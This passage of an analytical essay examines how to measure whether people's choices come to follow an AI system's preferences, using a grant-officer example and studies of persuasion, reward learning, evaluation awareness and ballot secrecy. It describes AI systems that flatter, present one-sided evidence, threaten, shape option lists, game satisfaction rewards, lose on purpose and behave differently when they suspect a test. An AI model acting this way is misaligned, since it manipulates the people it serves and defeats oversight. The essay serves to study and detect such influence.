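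*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an AI that learns its goal as it acts. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the world, so that the AI's actions can reveal the goal but not change it. It is *unriggable* if the AI's actions can't change the result on average. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the parents would give different answers, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

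The definitions were written for an AI that learns from people, but we can also apply them to a person who learns from an AI. Suppose Mara always follows the advice of the one expert the AI system sends her to. The system chooses a hydrologist if it wants barriers and a librarian if it wants the library, without knowing what either will say.

| What the experts would say | Type of learning | Mara's dependence score | Chance that the other expert would have changed her choice |
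|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | Uninfluenceable | 0 | 0 |
| Each is equally likely to recommend either project, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | 0 | 0.5 |
| The hydrologist always recommends barriers and the librarian always recommends the library | Riggable | 1 | 1 |

The middle row has the same problem as the followers and contrarians, where averages hide individual dependence. Armstrong and colleagues show that the difference matters with an example in which a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. The process is unriggable because the program is still equally likely to be aiming for a white win or a black one. But the program swaps the rewards because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

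They also suggest making any learning process uninfluenceable by using the result it would have reached if the AI had followed some fixed default behaviour. For Mara, that could mean signing whatever she would have signed if the system had never contacted her. This would protect her from flattery but also stop her acting on the news about the river. They warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A real officer revises her idea of what counts as a good reason as she reads, so her learning would rarely meet the definition unless she settled a great deal in advance.

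Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take it for granted that people's preferences change and that AI systems will affect them. An AI that tries to serve someone then has to use that person's judgement at some particular time, or some combination of judgements. They compared eight objectives:

| Whose judgement the AI serves | Main problem |
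|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI can gain by making them easier to please. |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI is free to change the person. |
| The person's at the start | The AI may prevent a genuine change of mind. |
| What the person's would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help them to improve on this, and it may still influence them. |
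| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of their judgement unchanged | The AI often has to do nothing. |
| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and can still influence people, for instance with clickbait. |
| One that the designers regard as correct | The designers have to decide which one is correct. |
| Every one that the person might come to have | The AI often has to do nothing. |

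For example, a recommender system could turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first step at −100 and every later one at +100. An AI that serves his judgement at each moment will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

The last objective resembles Turner's non-obstruction, since it requires the AI's conduct to be at least as good as doing nothing by every judgement the person could reach. Correcting a flood map would probably pass, because Mara would welcome accurate maps whether she cared more about floods or about reading. Teaching her to care less about reading would fail, because the Mara who still cared about it would object. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They already assume that the designers know exactly how the person's preferences would change,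 so better measurement wouldn't remove the trade-off.

These definitions protect different things. A system can still steer a vigilant person, as long as it remains worth having. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the AI's choices from affecting the result, but it requires a fixed account of what should determine that result. Carroll and colleagues don't fix such an account, and they find that someone still has to make a moral choice about which changes are acceptable.

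### Letting the person decide

Perhaps Mara should make that choice herself. Someone could tell her exactly how the AI system influenced her and ask whether she minds. She would probably approve of the river survey and resent the flattery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs, but adds that researchers disagree about where manipulation begins.

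But an AI can also produce the endorsement. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly but feels content and approves of what the assistant did, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

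Empirical studies show signs of this. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. However, ratings favoured debunking when the researchers pooled all four experiments and excluded the models' refusals. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that AI systems could steer shoppers towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing, and that ordinary disclosure labels did not seem enough to reveal the persuasion.

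Asking Mara in advance avoids some of this. In January she can't yet say whether the river survey should change her mind, but she can say that she wants to hear about new flood risks and doesn't want praise for agreeing. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their preferences change, which the paper's formal model doesn't directly allow. Rules made in advance will miss kinds of influence that nobody has thought of, and the system may have influenced Mara before January.

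The foundation could also test her endorsement for independence by having the AI system prepare two briefings, one while it wants barriers and one while it wants the library, and showing her both before she signs. It isn't enough that she would approve of her briefing whatever the system wanted, because a skilful adviser could get her to approve of a one-sided case for either project. If she still thinks the first briefing was fair after reading the second, her approval counts for more. If she feels the first one misled her, she has noticed the selective use of facts herself and can decide with all the facts from both. The test works less well if the system has already changed what she cares about, since she would then judge both briefings by the values it gave her.

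## Estimating whether a person's choices follow the AI's preferences

Preparing one briefing under each aim is a small version of a more general method. The technical staff could set the AI system's aim by coin toss before each grant, as in the flood report example, then compare what the officers sign under each aim. If officers sign for the library 60% of the time when the system favours it and 45% of the time when the system favours barriers, the estimated dependence score is 0.15.

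The closest published experiments give an AI a side to argue for, rather than resetting its aims, and measure how much people's opinions change.

### Experiments with an assigned side

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2023. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Both the participants' writing and their opinions in a later survey leaned towards that answer.

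Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly chose which of two leading candidates an AI would argue for. They ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, with more than 2,000 participants, and on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to a summary of Lin and colleagues' paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

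*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the first study, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions about 9 points further than in the control group, compared with 6 points for reading a short message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

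Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the position.

Randomly assigning people to an AI that argues for one candidate or the other lets researchers compare the effects of the two sides, as the independence test requires. Comparing persuasion with a control group that receives none is closer to Oberman's comparison of events with and without advice. If an AI that argues for a policy raises support by 9 points, and one that argues against it lowers support by 9, the 18-point difference between the groups depends on the AI's side. But if both conversations raised support by 9 points, perhaps because people warmed to the subject as they discussed it, none of the effect would depend on the AI's side.

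Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in their later training had effects 3.5 points apart, more than the 1.6 points the researchers would expect from ten times as much computing power in the initial training. An estimate could therefore be wrong after an update, even if the product keeps its name.

Models persuaded people best when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, and the number of factual claims explained about 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to the effect. But 30% of the claims in the most persuasive combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, so someone who takes the permissive view of evidence may have less reason to find the role of factual claims reassuring.

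### From opinions to signatures

A change in opinion does not always change a decision. Suppose that 100 officers rate their support for the library from 0 to 100, and each signs for it if the rating is above 50. If their ratings are evenly spread, a rise of 9 points changes about nine signatures. If half start at 20 and half at 80, the same rise changes none. Converting a 9-point persuasive effect into a dependence score therefore requires knowing how close people were to changing their decisions.

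Being assigned a side also differs from having an aim. A model instructed to argue for Harris does so in the conversation the researchers arranged. An AI system that had come to want something could wait for a better moment, praise Mara instead of arguing with her, or say nothing. The obliging Mara wouldn't respond to arguments anyway, because she only reads the register. These experiments test argument at nearly full strength, but leave out most of the other ways a person's choices could come to follow an AI's preferences.

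The participants were answering surveys and had little at stake, whereas Mara spends a public budget and has to defend her choices to a board. She probably knows more about floods than the average participant knows about a given policy, which may make her harder to persuade. But she works with the same system for months, while the participants used theirs for only a few minutes. The shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where AI systems steered people towards sponsored products, are closer to real decisions, although a shopper has no authority over anyone else.

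People in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the effects might therefore differ in real political settings. A warning could put people on their guard, in which case an unannounced attempt would work better. It could also make them pay closer attention to the arguments than they usually would.

### How many decisions a trial needs

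Suppose the foundation could run its own trial with thousands of officers. Let $p$ be the share who sign for the library when the system favours it, $q$ the share who do so when it favours barriers, and $n$ the number of decisions in each group. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 5,000 decisions in each group and both shares near 50%, the square root is 0.01 and the margin is about 2 percentage points. If the trial finds no difference, the true difference could still be up to 2 points in either direction. With 500 decisions in each group the margin is about 6 points, and with 50 it is about 20. Halving the margin takes four times as many decisions, so reducing it from 2 points to 1 would take 20,000 in each group.

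The foundation has only ten officers, and repeated decisions by the same officer provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people. Suppose the staff assign one aim to each officer's copy of the system and record 100 grants from each officer. If two decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the 1,000 grants by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so they contain about as much information as 92 independent decisions. The staff could avoid most of this loss by choosing a new aim at random before every grant. But an officer who has just read three surveys in favour of the library may still be thinking about them when the system starts to favour barriers.

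Testing many aims creates a different error. The dependence score is the largest difference between any two aims, so noise usually makes it too high. Suppose the staff test ten aims that have no effect on the decisions, with 5,000 decisions under each. The gap between the highest and lowest shares will still average about 2.2 percentage points. To correct for this, an evaluator can use half of the decisions to find the two aims furthest apart, then estimate their difference from the other half.

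Followers and contrarians cancel out in the averages, however many officers the staff study. To learn about individuals, the staff have to observe the same person repeatedly. They could find pairs of similar grants, set the system to favour a different project for each grant in a pair, and count how often the officer's choice changes between the two.

People sometimes change their choices for reasons unrelated to the AI system. Tom, who tosses a coin, would switch in half of the pairs. The staff therefore also need pairs in which the system's aim stays the same. Tom would switch in half of those too, which shows that the system isn't responsible. A contrarian who is otherwise consistent would switch whenever the aim changed and never when it didn't.

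If an officer makes 60 independent pairs of choices and never switches, her true rate of switching may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is given by:

$$(1-r)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.049$$

So the trial can't rule out a rate just under 5%. At 5% per grant, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of her next 20 grants depended on what the system wanted. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 pairs without a switch, or nearly six years at one pair a week.

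These calculations assume that the trial grants resemble the grants that matter. An AI system might leave small grants alone and use its influence only on an unusually large one. If it steered one grant in a hundred, a random sample of 60 would include no steered grants 55% of the time. Some powers can also be used only once. If Mara's authority covers a single vote on whether to sell the foundation's land, the staff would see only one decision, made under whatever aim the system has at the time. They could rehearse the vote with invented figures, but Mara would know that the rehearsal had no consequences.

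### A system that suspects a trial

The AI may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic checked its Claude Mythos 5.2 model for internal signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction.

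One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

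If a system that steers officers cut its influence by the same proportion when it suspected a trial, the staff would observe only about a fifth of its usual influence. Closer monitoring may not help as much as it once did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI misconduct are weakening.

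The size of this problem depends on how the system's aims influence a person's choices. The obliging Mara responds to an entry in a register, so her choices would be the same whether or not the system suspected a trial, provided that its aims had really changed. Flattery and selective evidence are things the system does, so a cautious system that suspected a trial could suspend them. The staff could hide the trial among ordinary grants, but that would deliberately expose real decisions to an aim that nobody at the foundation chose, so a second officer without access to the system would have to review each grant before the money went out.

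### What records of conversations can reveal

Researchers can avoid staged trials by studying ordinary conversations after they happen. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Language models classified the conversations to protect privacy. On a sample that people also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

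Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In one group of conversations, the assistant wrote romantic messages in full and told people when to send them, and people seemed to use them with little or no change.

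Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that the assistant had drafted and later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

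A study of transcripts can't measure dependence by itself. A transcript seldom reveals what a person values or what they do afterwards, which is why Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential. It also contains only the advice the assistant gave. Suppose a man asks whether to leave his job, the assistant encourages him and he resigns the next day. He might have stayed if the assistant had advised against leaving, or he might have resigned anyway.

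A person can also influence the assistant. In conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, the most common pattern was for the person to actively seek the distortion and build on it while the assistant agreed. The resulting match between them resembles the one between Mara and a system that learns its aims from her notes.

Disempowerment in this sense and dependence on an AI's preferences can occur separately. Someone who always follows an assistant that happens to share their values depends on it completely, but their actions still fit their values. An assistant that flatters everyone may leave a person with false beliefs regardless of its preferences.

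The records are still useful for deciding where to run a trial. Signs of actual harm were more common when people treated the assistant as an authority or were strongly attached to it, so the foundation might start with officers who ask the system what they should sign. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received more positive ratings than usual. This fits Oberman's assumption that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly, although people might instead rely on an adviser more because they are satisfied with it.

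The same caution applies to trends. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant, the people who chose to send feedback, or both might have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

### How often people overrule the AI

An office with no technical staff could at least count how often its officers reject the AI's recommendations. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching three trends for signs that people are losing control of their decisions: how often they reject the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority has become.

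A low override rate could mean that people have stopped thinking or that the AI is usually right. Suppose each grant decision is between two projects, one of which has the better case, and the system recommends the better project 97% of the time. An independent officer who always works out the better project for herself overrides the system 3% of the time. A deferring officer who approves the recommended project 90% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise overrides it 5% of the time. Judged by override rate alone, the deferring officer would seem more independent.

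The staff can tell them apart by secretly reversing a random sample of recommendations:

| | Independent officer | Deferring officer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the system's usual recommendations | 3% | 5% |
| Overrides reversed recommendations | 97% | 5% |
| Dependence on the recommendation | 0 | 0.9 |

Trends in override rates can mislead in the same way. If the system improved from 90% to 97% accuracy, the independent officer's overrides would fall from 10% to 3% even though she worked as before. Knowing how long each officer spends on a file would help. An officer who approves a forty-page file in twenty seconds probably hasn't weighed the case, whatever their override rate.

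Overrides also don't reveal what Boudreaux calls *agenda control*, where an AI influences a decision by shaping the list of options. If the system removes the library from the list before Mara sees it, she may still appear quite independent because she rejects the system's recommended barrier design and chooses another. To detect this, the staff would have to reset the system's aims before it draws up the list and see whether the options change.

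### Hiding the AI's aims from the person

A foundation with one person in Mara's role and a few grants a year can't run trials large enough to answer these questions. Besides capping and resetting her reliance on the system, it can block some of the ways the system's preferences reach her. It can keep the system's later aims from her, or keep her choice from the system until it is final.

| How the AI's preferences could affect the grant | Mara can't see the AI's aims | The AI can't see her choice until it is final |
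|---|---|---|
| She reads its objective in the register | Blocked | Open |
| It shows her only the evidence for its project | Open | Open |
| It threatens to report her expenses unless she signs for its project | Open, because the threat reveals the aim | Blocked only if it never learns what she chose |
| It cancels or rewrites forms that it dislikes | Open | Blocked, if nobody can change a final form |
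| It picked her for her views | Open | Open |

Hiding the register would stop the obliging Mara from following it. She might then start to think for herself, or use the system's recent messages to guess what it wants.

The staff can check whether Mara is able to tell what the system's aim is. They choose the aim by coin toss before each of 60 grants and ask her to guess it afterwards. If she has no clues, she should be right about 30 times, and she would get 37 or more right less than 5% of the time. A score that high would suggest that something reveals the aim to her, although she might notice the clue without acting on it.

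Hiding the system's aims has a drawback, because people can discount advice when they know what the adviser wants. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT talked with people who held misconceptions about economics and tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Mara can be more sceptical of the system's case for barriers if she knows that it wants them. Otherwise, she may mistake a one-sided briefing for a neutral one. Hiding the aims therefore works better with an officer who is eager to please than with one who reads critically, and it works best if the system doesn't advise her at all.

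### Hiding the choice from the AI

Secret ballots protect voters by hiding their choices from people who could punish them. The economist David Ricardo argued for secret voting in Britain in a posthumous essay published in 1824. He wrote that when a tenant would be ruined for voting against his landlord's wishes, it is "not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord". People who accuse an AI system of laundered influence are making the same argument, with the AI in the landlord's place.

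Rural Chile provides evidence of the effects of ballot secrecy. Until 1958, each Chilean party printed its own ballot papers, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. Many estates employed *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landlord's property. They were generally better off than nearby migrant labourers, so they had a lot to lose if the landlord expelled them. In May 1958 a new law introduced a single official ballot that listed every party.

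Baland and Robinson tested the effect of this reform in *Land and Power* (2006), a working paper later published as Baland and Robinson (2008). The working paper compares the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections across 246 municipalities. Landlords traditionally supported the right-wing parties, so if they had controlled their workers' votes, those parties should have lost the most support where inquilinos were most numerous.

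The right's share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and by 16.2 points in those with fewer. In the province of Colchagua it fell from about 70% to 22.5%. After adjusting for lasting differences between municipalities, Baland and Robinson found that in 1957 the right's share was about 6 points higher where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher. By 1965 they could no longer detect any relationship.

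*Land and Politics* describes a follow-up study, which found that the new ballot also reduced land prices by about 26% in areas where these ties between landlords and workers were common. This makes sense if buyers had been paying partly for the votes that came with an estate.

Other changes might explain some of the result. The Christian Democratic Party, founded in 1957, grew quickly in the 1960s with a reform programme that appealed to rural voters. The number of registered voters also rose, and because nobody recorded how many inquilinos voted, Baland and Robinson had to make assumptions about that number. Their estimates became weaker, and some lost statistical significance, when they allowed each province to follow its own trend. The effect was also smaller and less certain in the 1961 election. Baland and Robinson had expected politics to adjust gradually, but a slow rise of the Christian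 Democrats would produce the same delay.

The study also varied only what landlords could see, not what they wanted, since most of them wanted right-wing parties to win throughout. The result is therefore evidence about one route of influence, in which someone powerful watches people's choices and punishes the wrong ones. In Mara's case, that route is the threat over her expenses. Secrecy wouldn't stop a voter from following a landlord they admired, or an officer from following the register because it's convenient.

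The choice also has to stay secret in practice. Baland and Robinson note that French ballots before 1913 often had slight differences in thickness, colour or size that let officials work out how someone had voted. An AI system with access to the foundation's files might similarly infer Mara's choice from her drafts, her calendar or the builders she telephones.

The largest difference between Mara and a Chilean farm worker is that she signs alone. The farm worker's ballot went into a box with many others, and the published total didn't reveal how he or she had voted. When the foundation announces flood barriers, everyone knows what Mara chose. The system can then reward or punish her, and if she expects this, it can affect what she signs. Keeping her choice secret until it is final prevents the system from selectively rewriting or cancelling her form, but protecting her from reprisals requires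 another rule limiting what the system can do to her afterwards.

The foundation could instead have several officers vote in secret and announce only the winning project. With three officers, the system couldn't be sure that Mara had voted for the winning project unless it knew that one of the other two had voted against it. A larger group would hide her vote better but leave her with less power, and the handover was meant to give her power.

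### Comparing officers who have no contact with the AI

The foundation could also have some officers work without the AI system and compare their grants with those of officers who use it. It should assign officers to the two groups at random. If officers chose for themselves, the ones who already agreed with the system might be more willing to work with it.

This comparison measures the effect of using the system, not how far choices depend on its preferences. Suppose 70% of the officers who use the system sign for barriers, compared with 55% of those who don't. The system's preferences might explain the difference, but so might honest news about the river that it would have shared regardless of those preferences. And if the system favours what the officers would have chosen anyway, the two groups may not differ, even if the officers who use it would choose whatever it preferred.

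A change in the system's aims helps to separate these explanations. Suppose retraining in May makes the system favour the library:

| Share signing for barriers | Before May | After May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who use the system | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Officers without contact | 55% | 53% | −2 points |

The second group shows how much would probably have changed anyway, perhaps because the weather improved. The remaining 18 points estimate how much the change in the system's aims affected the officers who use it. Baland and Robinson used the same reasoning when they compared municipalities with many and few inquilinos before and after the reform. The study of Supreme Court justices also used it, comparing their votes under the president who appointed them with their votes under later presidents. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount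 without the retraining. If the retraining also made the system better at reading flood maps, the 18 points would include the effect of better advice.

Contact is hard to prevent completely. Officers in the second group may have lunch with colleagues who use the system, or read a staff newsletter that it helped to write. Its aims would then affect both groups, and the comparison would understate its influence. The two groups' choices may also shift in the same direction if the second group consults a different AI system with similar training. And if the system had a say in hiring all ten officers, comparing groups drawn by lottery can't measure the effect of that earlier influence, because it is present in both groups.
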